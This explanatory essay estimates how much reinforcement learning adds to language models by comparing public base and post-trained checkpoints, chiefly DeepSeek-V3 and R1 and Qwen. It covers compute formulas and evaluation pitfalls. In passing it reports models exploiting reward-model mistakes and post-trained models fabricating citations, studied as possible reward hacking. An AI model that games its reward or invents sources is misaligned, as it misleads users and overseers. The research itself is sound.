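# Measuring how much reinforcement learning adds to a language model by comparing open-weight base and trained checkpoints

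## What does a pair of checkpoints measure?

Developers train a large language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, over trillions of tokens of text. This produces a base model, which can continue a passage fluently but has not been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Post-training is everything the developer then does to the model's weights, the billions of numbers set during pretraining. A few developers publish the weights from both before and after post-training. These paired checkpoints share one pretraining run, so the amount of pretraining cannot explain a difference between their scores on the same test.

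Post-training mostly combines two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and earns a reward for those that pass an automatic check. The Chinese company DeepSeek used both methods to turn its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, into the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. It also trained a variant, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning (RL) to the base model without SFT first, which is known as zero-RL.

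Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, describe the zero-RL procedure in detail. For each question the model generated 16 attempts. On a maths problem a rule compared the final answer with the known solution; on a programming problem the code had to pass a set of tests. The algorithm then graded each attempt against its siblings:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

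If 4 of the 16 attempts are right and the reward depends only on correctness, each right attempt gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the right attempts more probable and the wrong ones less probable.

### Counting training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into a training run. For language models a short rule gives a good approximation:

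training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

*Estimation*, the methods page of Epoch AI, a research organisation that keeps a database of AI models, counts about 6 FLOP per active parameter per token of training. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model makes a prediction, which is 2 FLOP. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as much computation, which adds 4. Only active parameters count because mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parts. DeepSeek-V3-Base has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token, and it was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting all the parameters would give a figure 18 times too large.

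Where a developer discloses its hardware, a second way to estimate compute is to multiply the chips' peak speed by the chip-hours used and by the fraction of that speed the chips achieved. For Meta's Llama 3-70B, the rule gives 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the chip-hours give 9.8 × 10²⁴, according to the data behind Epoch AI's *Compute vs accuracy*, which uses a figure in between. Even "known" compute can be uncertain by about half.

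### Estimating compute from benchmark scores

Many developers disclose neither token counts nor chip-hours. For their models Epoch AI has a fallback, which is to impute the compute from benchmark scores:

1. Collect models whose training compute is known, together with their scores on many benchmarks.
2. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) of score against the logarithm of compute.
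3. Take the score of the undisclosed model, find that height on the curve, and read off the compute below it.
4. Hold out some of the scores and repeat, to see whether the estimates stay reasonable, then combine them with anything else known about the developer's resources.

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, write a curve of this kind as

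score = y₀ + L · σ(a + b · log₁₀ C), with σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

where C is pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the climb, and a and b set its position and steepness. (They fit it to the upper edge of the observed scores, the 98th percentile at each level of compute, whereas Epoch AI looks for the curve that best matches the scores.) Reading the curve backwards means solving for C. With p = (score − y₀) / L, the share of the climb completed,

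log₁₀ C = [ln(p / (1 − p)) − a] / b

The inversion is more sensitive to small changes in p near the ceiling. One extra percentage point at p = 0.95 changes the estimated logarithm of compute about five times as much as it does at p = 0.5.

Epoch AI used the method for 11 models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, when it compared the growth of training compute inside and outside China. It kept the imputed values out of its main dataset because they were more speculative than the rest. It also advises against using such values to study how scores depend on compute, because that would be circular.

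All of this assumes that the undisclosed model turns compute into score about as efficiently as the models on the curve. To account for this, Epoch AI restricted the fit for the leading models of 2024 to models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. RL also changes efficiency, and such a restriction does not capture that change unless the curve already includes many models trained with RL.

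### Why reinforcement learning breaks the estimate

DeepSeek-R1 makes a good test because its pretraining compute is known. It scored 71.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Llama 3.1-405B, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, scored 51% in tests run by Epoch AI. Epoch AI also found that scores on this benchmark rise by around 12 points for every tenfold increase in compute above 10²⁴ FLOP. At that rate, R1 appears to have needed about 2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, nearly 600 times its actual pretraining compute. This estimate is crude because it extends a straight line past most of the data and mixes two evaluators' test conditions, but no plausible refinement would remove an error of that size.

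Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* quotes Ege Erdil's estimate that the RL for R1 took about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly 20% of the compute used for pretraining. At 12 points per tenfold increase in pretraining compute, 20% more pretraining would have added about one point on GPQA Diamond. RL added far more than that on the tests it suits. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its RL run.

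OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, shows the same thing with a different curve. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fits a sigmoid to OpenAI's own models, which implies that GPT-4o would have needed roughly nine times its pretraining compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. This factor is called the compute-equivalent gain. OpenAI most likely increased the actual training compute by less than 20%. Someone who estimated o1's training compute from its score, assuming it was an ordinary model, would have overestimated it roughly eightfold and could not have detected the error from the score alone.

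The algebra shows where the error enters. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combine many benchmarks into one capability number and relate it to compute by

capability = k · ln(compute) + b

where b stands for the quality of the algorithms. A training method that raises b by some amount Δb raises capability at the same compute. An estimator who still uses the old b will overstate compute by a factor of exp(Δb / k). Their own data contain the shift. A forecast made from the trend up to September 2024 would have come out slightly too low for the following year, and every model that advanced the frontier after that point was a reasoning model.

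How badly the estimate fails depends on the test. Zhang and colleagues found that base models already lie close to the post-trained boundary on MMLU-Pro, which mostly tests knowledge, but far below it on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark and on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions. They also estimated the best score a 13-billion-parameter model could reach at the start and end of the period their data covers. That score rose from 3% to 94% on hard MATH problems and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Better and longer pretraining accounts for part of both rises, because the figures hold model size fixed but not compute. Still, a curve fitted to the maths scores of early models is nearly useless for later ones, while a curve fitted to knowledge scores degrades more slowly.

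It is hard to fix this problem by fitting a new curve to reasoning models alone, because there are few data points. Epoch AI could not fit a good curve for the Qwen, DeepSeek or Grok families, and it left o1 out of its general trend because it lacked a compute estimate for that model.

### Uplift, and what it is mistaken for

On the same crude trend line as before, a model with R1's pretraining compute should score about 38% on GPQA Diamond, so R1 scored about 33 points higher than expected. To tell how many of those points came from post-training and how many from an unusually good pretraining run, we also need the score of R1's base model. Here, uplift means the later checkpoint's score minus the earlier one's on a stated test under stated conditions, where both checkpoints come from the same pretraining run. The subtraction removes whatever pretraining contributed to both scores.

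The choice of checkpoints determines which training stages a comparison measures. RL is the only training stage between V3-Base and R1-Zero, so comparing them isolates RL from other stages. Comparing V3-Base with R1 measures all of post-training: a small round of SFT on readable reasoning, a round of RL, a second SFT round on about 800,000 examples, and a final round of RL that also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness. The effect of the extra stages varies by benchmark. R1 scores 37 points higher than R1-Zero on IFEval, which tests instruction following, but only 2 points higher on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Attributing the whole difference between V3-Base and R1 to RL would therefore be nearly right for competition maths but badly wrong for instruction following.

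Longer answers at test time complicate both comparisons. A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers, and it tends to score higher when it has room to write more, even with the same weights. Epoch AI found that switching on "extended thinking" in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet makes the output 10 to 20 times longer. The resulting gain requires no further training. Yet the effects of training and length are hard to separate, because RL itself teaches a model to write more. Late in R1-Zero's training, Guo and colleagues raised the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and accuracy and answer length both jumped. Published scores usually include the benefit of length without identifying it. Epoch AI bases its capability index on each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, according to its *Included benchmarks*.

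### Calibrating on public pairs

If the uplift is measurable where both checkpoints are public, it can serve as a correction where only the final model is. Write f for the fitted curve, S for the score of the undisclosed model and U for the uplift found in public pairs. The corrected estimate is then

compute ≈ f⁻¹(S − U)

Subtracting the typical gain from a model's score gives an estimate of what the model would have scored without the training in question. An outsider could estimate the compute from that score and compare the result with the figure a developer reports.

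The earlier checkpoint has to be the same kind of model as those used to fit the curve. Epoch AI's data consist largely of chat and instruction-tuned versions, such as Llama 3.1-405B-Instruct, which have already had some post-training. Subtracting the full gain from base model to reasoning model and then consulting that curve would remove the benefit of instruction tuning from the reasoning model's score but not from the curve, so the compute estimate would be too low. The analyst can fit the curve to base models instead, but Zhang and colleagues found that base models' scores are less orderly, with models trained on more compute quite often scoring below those trained on less. The analyst can also measure uplift from the instruction-tuned checkpoint, if that checkpoint has had no reasoning training.

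Calibration requires a clean pair, meaning two checkpoints that certainly share an origin and whose intervening training is known. DeepSeek's instruction-tuned model, DeepSeek-V3, does not form a clean pair with R1. As Epoch AI points out, DeepSeek trained it partly by distillation, on the outputs of an earlier version of R1, so its "before" score already includes some of the gain from reasoning training. *The promise of reasoning models*, also from Epoch AI, considers it likely that the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok-3 was trained on reasoning models' outputs too, because it does so well on competition maths. With closed models, even the choice of which checkpoints to pair is a guess, since OpenAI's o3, for example, may descend from GPT-4o or from GPT-4.1.

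Calibration also requires that gains carry over from the public pairs to the model in question. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) provides some support for this. In this controlled study, models of 10 sizes were trained on up to 6.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and then fine-tuned on puzzles. At any fixed size, the checkpoints with stronger pretraining also scored higher after SFT, so a final score still carries information about pretraining. But keeping the same order doesn't mean that the checkpoints gained equally, and the largest of those runs used about one fifty-thousandth of the compute of DeepSeek-V3-Base.

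Other evidence suggests that a single uplift figure won't transfer across all models and benchmarks. On hard MATH problems, Zhang and colleagues found that newer models raised the boundary mainly at high compute, with little sign of a systematic rise among small models. An uplift measured on small public pairs could therefore be too low for a large undisclosed pair. Gains also vary by benchmark. About 10% of the benchmarks that Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning, while scores on most of the others rose by more than 5 points. The correction therefore has to come from the same benchmark and, ideally, from pairs of similar scale. At the slope given above for GPQA Diamond, a 12-point error in the uplift makes the compute estimate wrong by a factor of ten.

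## What makes a pair a fair comparison?

A measured uplift can easily be wrong by 12 points, because the two checkpoints may differ in more than RL or because the test format may favor one of them. A base model and a reasoning model respond differently to the same question, so a format that suits one can badly understate the other's ability.

### The public pairs

In a zero-RL pair, such as DeepSeek-V3-Base and R1-Zero, the whole uplift comes from RL. Outside researchers have made many more such pairs by running RL on Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open-weight models.

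Most developers release only a full post-training pair, meaning the base model and the finished product. The uplift then combines the effects of SFT, RL and often preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026) collected 14 such pairs from four families for *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*. They warn that the developers have not fully disclosed their recipes, but still use "RL" as a loose label for all the finished models. This matters little when they ask whether post-training narrows the range of problems a model can solve, since SFT and preference training can narrow it too. It would be a serious mistake in an estimate of what RL alone contributes.

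A few developers publish a checkpoint after every stage, which lets anyone split the total. With each name standing for that checkpoint's score,

final − base = (SFT − base) + (preference − SFT) + (final − preference)

The last bracket is what RL added after all the earlier training. RL applied directly to the base model might have added more, because the model would have had to learn from RL some of what it had learned from SFT.

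| Family | Public checkpoints | Training between them | Kind of pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | V3-Base, R1-Zero, R1 | RL alone for R1-Zero; two rounds each of SFT and RL for R1 | Zero-RL and full |
| Qwen2.5 | Base and instruct models; other groups' RL models | SFT, preference training and RL for the instruct models; RL alone for models such as SimpleRL-Zoo | Zero-RL and full |
| Qwen3 | Base and finished models in six sizes up to 30B parameters | Distillation from larger Qwen3 models | Full, but distilled |
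| Qwen3.5 | Base and finished models in several sizes | Not fully disclosed | Full |
| Olmo 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | Base, SFT, preference-trained and RL models; a zero-RL model at 7B | Separate stages, with public data | Every stage public |
| Tülu 3 (Allen Institute for AI) | SFT, preference-trained and RL models built on Meta's Llama 3.1 base | Separate stages, with public data; Meta's pretraining data is not public | Every post-training stage public |
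| MiMo-7B (Xiaomi) | Base, SFT, RL and zero-RL models | SFT then RL, or RL alone | Zero-RL and full |
| Gemma 4 (Google) | Base and finished models up to 31B | Not fully disclosed | Full |
| Ministral 3 (Mistral) | Base and finished models from 3B upwards | Not fully disclosed | Full |

Some open-weight models are released without their base model. In August 2025, OpenAI released its gpt-oss models only in post-trained form. Alibaba also appears to have withheld the base models for its two largest Qwen3 reasoning models, which have 32 billion and 235 billion parameters.

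### Confirming that one checkpoint descends from the other

Matching names on a download page are weak evidence of a shared pretraining run. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, checks the weights themselves. The method treats the numbers in each checkpoint as one long list and computes the cosine between the lists:

cosine = Σ aᵢbᵢ / √(Σ aᵢ² · Σ bᵢ²)

Post-training changes the weights only slightly, so the weights of a base model and a checkpoint trained from it should have a cosine similarity close to 1, while those of two models trained from different random starting points should have a similarity close to 0. All seven base-and-instruct pairs tested from the SmolLM2, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families had a similarity of 0.99 or more.

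The SFT version of OLMo 2 1B, an earlier model from the Allen Institute, failed the check. It had a cosine of 0.00 with the main version of the published base model across all 112 matrices that Altaf compared, so the two did not share even a random starting point. Anyone who downloaded the default files and subtracted one score from the other would have compared two unrelated models. The likely parent, which matched the SFT model at 0.995, was the final checkpoint of a late pretraining run that the institute had published separately.

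The check cannot always identify the exact parent. Two other late runs of the same OLMo model, which the institute describes as exploratory, also had a cosine similarity of 0.991 with the SFT checkpoint. A high cosine similarity also doesn't show what kind of training happened between two checkpoints.

### Training other than RL

Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) illustrates three ways in which a real pair departs from the ideal of one base model plus RL.

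A base model may already have trained on reasoning data before post-training begins. Qwen3's pretraining covered about 36 trillion tokens. In the second of three stages, Qwen Team trained the models on about 5 trillion tokens with a larger share of science, code, reasoning and synthetic text. Its older maths and code models generated part of the synthetic data, which included question-and-answer pairs and instructions. The "base" model had therefore already received some of the training that post-training normally provides.

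Such data can increase or reduce uplift. It raises the base model's score, which leaves less room for improvement, but it may also give RL better habits to reinforce, which raises the final score. When two families show different uplifts, part of the difference may reflect where each developer ended pretraining and began post-training.

SFT can also produce much of the gain that a careless reader would credit to RL. For its two largest models, Qwen Team first ran SFT on long worked solutions, then RL on 3,995 automatically checkable problems, then more SFT, then a broader round of RL. During the first RL round, the 235-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024 rose from 70.1% to 85.1%, a gain of 15 points for a model that could already solve most of the problems. Qwen Team gives no AIME score for the base model, but if that score was near 15.6%, where R1-Zero's was at the start of training,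 the first SFT round added more than 50 points.

Even those 50 points would partly reflect RL, because the solutions for that SFT round were generated by QwQ-32B, an earlier Qwen reasoning model trained with RL. By imitating them, the new model acquired some of what QwQ-32B had learned through RL. The uplift from base to finished model would include that gain, but the compute for the new model's own RL run would leave out the compute used for QwQ-32B's RL.

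For Qwen3's six smaller models, Qwen Team replaced this sequence with distillation. Each smaller model first learned to imitate answers written by a larger model. It then wrote its own answers, and training moved its probabilities for each next token closer to the larger model's. Qwen Team reports that this gave better results than RL and took less compute.

Distillation violates the assumption that pretraining compute is the same for both models in the pair, because the student's gain depends on the teacher's pretraining as well as its own. Qwen3-4B's possible teachers are the 32-billion-parameter model and the 235-billion-parameter model with 22 billion active parameters. All three trained on roughly the same number of tokens, so by the rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, pretraining the teacher took between five and eight times as much compute as pretraining the student.

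If Alibaba did publish bases only for the distilled sizes, outsiders have no Qwen3 pair in which Alibaba turned the base into the finished model by running RL on it. The available pairs would still show roughly what small models can reach, but they would probably overstate what RL alone would have done for them. The cosine check doesn't detect this problem, since the distilled Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-8B pairs both pass it. The same caution applies to DeepSeek's R1-Distill models, which are Qwen and Llama models fine-tuned on R1's answers. DeepSeek-V3-Base has a smaller problem, which comes from what its pretraining data contained.

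### Putting a question to a base model

Given only an exam question, a base model may answer it or write more exam questions, since pages with exam questions often continue that way. Testers therefore usually put a few solved examples before the question, so that the model continues the pattern and answers it. This is called few-shot prompting. A post-trained model has instead learned to reply within a chat template, which uses fixed markers to show where the user's message ends and the reply begins.

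Software then has to find the answer in the output. *Position* (2025), a paper on the pitfalls of testing base models for reasoning, describes a model that chose a wrong option and then explained why it was wrong. A program that reads only the first letter marks this as simply wrong. The paper also argues more broadly that pretraining optimises for plausible text rather than correct text, so a wrong answer may not be the model's best attempt at a correct one.

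This is a good reason not to read a base model's score as a measure of its reasoning ability. Uplift is still meaningful, because measuring it only requires a stated procedure that other people can repeat. But the size of the uplift depends on that procedure. For example, a few-shot prompt that makes a correct solution the natural continuation will raise the base score and shrink the uplift.

Giving both models the same prompt does not remove the problem, as an experiment on invented citations shows. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, put 900 questions to twelve open-weight checkpoints taken from before and after various stages of post-training. A request for citations sharply raised the rate of fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the three base models. Writing D for the post-trained rate minus the base rate,

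D(with the request) − D(without it) ≈ 47.8 points

With three more checkpoints, the figure was 41.5 points. Reasoning tests may not show a swing that large. Still, subtracting the base model's score from the trained model's removes the prompt's effect only if the prompt affects both scores equally, and here the effects were far from equal.

### Token budget, temperature and other settings

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the remaining choices matter by changing one setting at a time for nine reasoning models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. The tests were AIME 2024 (30 problems), AMC 2023 (40) and MATH-500 (500).

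| What changed | Largest effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random seed, over 20 runs | 15 points on AIME, 13 on AMC |
| Temperature, from 0 to 1 | 15 points |
| Top-p | 8 points |
| Computing cluster, among five | 8 points on AIME for one model, 6 for another |
| Evaluation software, between two packages | 4.5 points on AIME for one model, none for another |

Temperature controls how often a model picks a less probable next token, and top-p excludes the least probable ones. Higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable results. The paper describes the variation between seeds as a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points. But independent attempts at 30 problems cannot produce a standard deviation above about 9 points, so 15 makes more sense as the difference between the best and worst runs.

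The token budget matters because an answer cut off at the limit usually counts as wrong. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that tighter limits lowered scores, especially on problems with long solutions. Leaving out the chat template also hurt instruction-tuned models, while base models such as Qwen2.5-Math may do better without one. Published evaluations differ in token budget, chat template and the number of attempts they average over. For the 21 models Hochlehnert and colleagues surveyed, developers allowed from 3,000 to 32,768 tokens and averaged over 1 to 64 attempts.

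A tester can keep all these settings the same for both models or choose the best ones for each. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend tuning them separately. Oh and colleagues similarly gave a light tool-use framework only to the base models, because the framework lowered the post-trained models' scores.

Tuning the settings separately for each checkpoint gives a better estimate of what training added, because it excludes gains that a change of prompt could have achieved alone. With identical settings, the measured gain also includes the convenience of a model that works well with an ordinary prompt. Users benefit from that convenience, but it should not be counted as a gain in problem-solving. When the uplift is used to correct a compute estimate, the earlier checkpoint must also be tested with the method that produced the scores on the fitted curve.

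Tuning settings on the test itself introduces a small bias. Suppose all 11 temperatures from 0 to 1 work equally well, the tester averages ten runs at each, and single runs have a standard deviation of 5 points. Each average then has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and the highest of the 11 will look about 2.5 points better than it is. Using separate questions to choose the temperature avoids this. Trying the same number of settings for each checkpoint at least makes the bias similar for both.

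Developers' published scores often meet neither standard. Qwen Team tested its base models on GPQA with five solved examples in the prompt. It tested the finished models by sampling ten answers per question at a temperature of 0.6, with a limit of 32,768 tokens per answer. The largest model scored 47.5% as a base and 71.1% when finished, but the 24-point difference includes the effects of changing the prompt, sampling and answer length as well as the training. With thinking mode off, the finished model scored 62.9%.

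The GPQA questions seem to be the same for the base and finished models. Qwen Team labels the base test only "GPQA" and the later one "GPQA-Diamond", but most of the base scores it lists match a whole number of correct answers out of 198, the number of questions in GPQA Diamond. For example, the 47.5% is 94 out of 198. For maths, Qwen Team reports the base models on MATH and the finished ones on MATH-500, a smaller selection, so subtracting one score from the other would also mix two sets of questions.

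### When the base score is too low

If the base model's score is too low, the measured gain from RL is too high by the same amount. In *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (2025), Chandak, Goel and Prabhu took seven widely shared papers on RL for language models and compared the scores they gave for models before RL with the official Qwen figures or those of Hochlehnert and colleagues. Most of the papers had reported much lower base scores. In several cases, the model's score after RL was below its score before RL when tested properly.

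A base model may score low because the prompt is in the wrong format, the grading program cannot find the answer in the output, the temperature is unsuitable, the token limit is too short, or the prompt contains no solved examples. If RL mainly teaches the model to cope with such a test, better prompting could achieve the same thing without training.

*Spurious Rewards*, one of the seven papers, shows how much a reported gain can depend on the base model's measured score. It trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a maths-focused base model, with rewards for correct answers and reported a gain of 28.8 points on MATH-500. Training with random rewards gained 21.4 points, and rewarding only correct formatting gained 16.4. These gains were measured from a base model score of about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured the same model at 64.3%, and *SimpleRL-Zoo* independently reported 63.6%.

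Measured from the higher baseline of 64.3%, the gain falls to about 14 points for correct rewards, 6 for random rewards and 1 for formatting rewards. Formatting rewards had therefore recovered almost exactly the 15 points between the low baseline and the higher one, as we would expect if most of the missing points were lost on correct solutions in the wrong format.

A fair objection to this calculation is that a better test might have raised the trained model's score as well, leaving the uplift unchanged. Chandak and colleagues compared published figures and did not rerun the trained models, so they cannot rule this out. They ask researchers to release trained weights and individual outputs so that others can check.

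Other RL models trained from the same base do have public weights, and Hochlehnert and colleagues tested three of them under the same conditions as the base. They scored between 76.5% and 79.4% on MATH-500, which is 12 to 15 points above the base. These gains are much closer to the corrected figure of 14 points than to the reported 28.8. For this model and this test, about half of the claimed gain was probably measurement error. The fraction for the other six papers is unknown.

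Hochlehnert and colleagues also reran several models trained by RL from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. The starting model scored 28.7% on AIME 2024, averaged over ten runs. Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several maths tests, but in the rerun their three models scored between 28.9% and 31.3% on AIME, too close to the starting score to count as an improvement. DeepScaleR, which scored 37.0% on AIME, was the only model in this group whose gains held up across the tests.

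Based on these results, Hochlehnert and colleagues called the improvements from RL modest. Their conclusion is strongest for RL that follows distillation, where the starting model has already learned from R1's long solutions. However, RL applied directly to Qwen2.5 base models did produce statistically significant gains in their tests.

Even a careful standard test can give a misleading score for a particular base model. In the same study, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B base scored 3.3% on MATH-500, against 57.5% for its instruction-tuned version and 51.7% for the maths-focused base of the same size. Some of that gap must reflect real differences in training, but a score so close to zero on a test that includes easy problems suggests that the scoring software could not read many of the answers. Testers should read a sample of the outputs before using such a score as a baseline.

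### Giving both models the same preparation

If two models differ in how familiar they are with a type of test, one remedy is to familiarize both with it. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tried this on 56 base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. "Training on the test task" means preparing a model for a kind of question, for instance by adding multiple-choice exercises to its pretraining data. Unlike contamination, it does not involve the test questions themselves.

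They fitted accuracy A to pretraining compute C with

A = α · max(0, log C − cₑ) + θN + r

Here r is the accuracy of random guessing, cₑ is the log compute at which models begin to do better than chance, and α is the slope above that point. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. θ was 7 points on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, and 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

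Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned all the models on the same data. For MMLU they used about 100,000 questions from other multiple-choice tests, and for GSM8K about 600,000 worked maths problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones. θ fell to half a point on both tests, and the difference between old and new models was no longer statistically significant.

A second experiment supports their explanation. They fine-tuned some of the older models and left untouched copies as a control group. This gave the fine-tuned models an advantage of 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, close to the one that newer models had shown. Fine-tuning both groups further on the same data removed the advantage, so the method can cancel an advantage that the experimenters created themselves.

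Three passes through the maths data come to about 600 million tokens. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on them takes 2.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Pretraining the same model on 2 trillion tokens would take more than 3,000 times as much compute.

The equivalent procedure for a pair of checkpoints is to fine-tune the base and RL models on the same examples, then measure how much better the RL model performs. Any remaining gain goes beyond familiarity with the task. If the gain disappears, ordinary SFT could have supplied it.

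Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, however, compared models from different pretraining runs. Applying their method to a base model and its own RL-trained descendant raises two difficulties. Fine-tuning on short worked solutions could make the reasoning model abandon the long working that RL had taught it, which would remove part of the effect being measured. And 600,000 maths problems are hardly neutral preparation, since DeepSeek used only slightly more examples in the second SFT round for R1. A gentler version would use a few hundred examples that demonstrate the answer format on topics unrelated to the test. This would remove most format failures and leave the difference in skill largely unchanged.

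### Sampling error in an uplift

Perfectly matched conditions still leave an error from the questions themselves. AIME 2024 contains 30 problems, and another 30 of the same general difficulty would have given a different score. With n questions, one attempt at each and an average accuracy p, the standard error is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 9.1 points on the 30 problems of AIME and 3.6 points on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond. A 95% interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 50% on AIME is compatible with a true accuracy from 32% to 68%.

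An uplift compares two models on the same questions, which usually helps. A problem that is hard for the base model tends to be hard for its descendant too, so some of the luck in the selection cancels. To take advantage of this, the tester computes the difference dᵢ between the two models' scores on each question, averages the differences to get the uplift U, and uses their spread:

SE(U) = √(Σ(dᵢ − U)² / (n(n − 1)))

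Suppose a base model solves 6 of 30 problems, and the RL-trained model solves the same 6 and 9 others. The uplift is 30 percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent would give a standard error of 11.7 points, while the paired formula gives 8.5. If the RL-trained model had solved only 3 of the original 6 and 12 others, the uplift would be the same, but pairing would not reduce the standard error. Testers need results for each question because a published table of averages would look the same in both cases.

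Even the better of these results is imprecise, with a 95% interval for the uplift of about 13 to 47 points. The same proportions on GPQA Diamond would give a standard error of 3.3 points and an interval of about 24 to 36 points.

Many developers average over repeated attempts, and Qwen Team takes 64 per AIME problem. This reduces the luck of individual attempts but not the luck in the choice of problems. Write pᵢ for a model's chance of solving problem i and m for the number of attempts at each problem. The squared standard error of a single model's score is then

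SE² = [variance of pᵢ + average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) / m] / n

Only the second term shrinks as m grows. Suppose the model's chances of solving the 30 problems are spread evenly from 0% to 100%. The standard error is then 9.1 points with one attempt at each problem, 5.4 with 64 attempts, and 5.3 with unlimited attempts. If the model always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, the error stays at 9.1 regardless of the number of attempts. Reasoning models may be closer to this second case than their base models are, since Oh and colleagues found that post-training moves success rates on tasks towards 0% or 100%.

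The same limit applies to the uplift. RL may take some problems from nearly impossible to easy and leave others unchanged, and 30 problems are too few to estimate the proportions accurately. Repeating the evaluation ten times, as Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend, still helps because it reduces the error from variation between runs. Only more questions can reduce the remaining error, and halving it takes four times as many. Pooling AIME 2024 with AIME 2025 would reduce the standard error at 50% accuracy from 9.1 to 6.5 points.

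These errors have a large effect on compute estimates. At the slope of 12 points per tenfold increase in compute on GPQA Diamond, one standard error of 3.3 points in the uplift changes the estimate by a factor of about 1.9. Some of this error cancels when the undisclosed model answers the same questions as the public pair, because a set of problems that happens to suit RL raises both models' scores. The rest remains because two models trained by different developers will not improve on exactly the same problems.

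## How much did training add to DeepSeek-V3?

The answer depends on which checkpoints we compare. In DeepSeek's published AIME 2024 results, R1 scores 41 points above V3 and 64 points above V3-Base, but the last round of RL in R1's training added less than 2 points. Each figure is a correct difference between two checkpoints from the same pretraining run, but to interpret it we need to know which checkpoint DeepSeek trained from which.

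### One base and three descendants

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 and R1-Zero in January 2025, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining DeepSeek's models. Updated versions of V3 and R1 followed in March and May 2025. All scores below are for the original versions.

DeepSeek trained V3, R1-Zero and R1 separately, each from V3-Base. V3 is the instruction-tuned chat model. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek post-trained it with SFT on 1.5 million examples and then RL. During RL, rules checked the answers to maths and coding problems, and a reward model, a second neural network that grades answers, handled questions that rules could not check. V3 has therefore had some RL, so subtracting its score from R1's compares two ways of post-training the same base.

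RL was the only training added to make R1-Zero. An attempt earned one reward for a correct final answer and another for placing the reasoning between two fixed tags. Guo and colleagues did not use a neural reward model here, because a model under heavy RL can learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The questions came from mathematics, programming, science and logic. The run lasted 10,400 steps, with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each question, or about 5.3 million attempts in all.

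R1's training had more stages. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand long worked solutions to get a checkpoint called Dev1, then trained Dev1 with RL on reasoning problems to get Dev2. Dev2 generated most of a new set of about 600,000 correct solutions. DeepSeek added about 200,000 examples of writing, factual questions and other tasks, then went back to V3-Base and fine-tuned it on the combined set to get Dev3. A final round of RL on Dev3 produced R1. R1's weights therefore descend from V3-Base through Dev3 alone, and Dev1 and Dev2 influenced R1 only through the training examples.

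### Compute on each side

Pretraining V3-Base took 2.664 million GPU-hours on Nvidia's H800 chips (about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP), according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000 GPU-hours, and V3's own post-training took 5,000.

Two figures for the RL conflict. Erdil's estimate of 6 × 10²³ FLOP, which Epoch AI relies on, assumes that the model generated about 2 trillion tokens. That works out to 8 FLOP per active parameter per token, as expected if generating a token takes 2 and learning from it takes 6. Erdil made the estimate before DeepSeek disclosed its GPU-hours. In the supplement to the revised R1 paper, Guo and colleagues report 101,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the SFT data and 41,000 for R1.

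DeepSeek disclosed 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero and R1 together, which is too few for 2 trillion tokens. Pretraining took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. At the same speed, training on 2 trillion tokens would take 360,000 GPU-hours, not counting the time to generate them. Even if all 5.3 million attempts in the R1-Zero run had reached the maximum length, they would have totaled only 0.21 trillion tokens.

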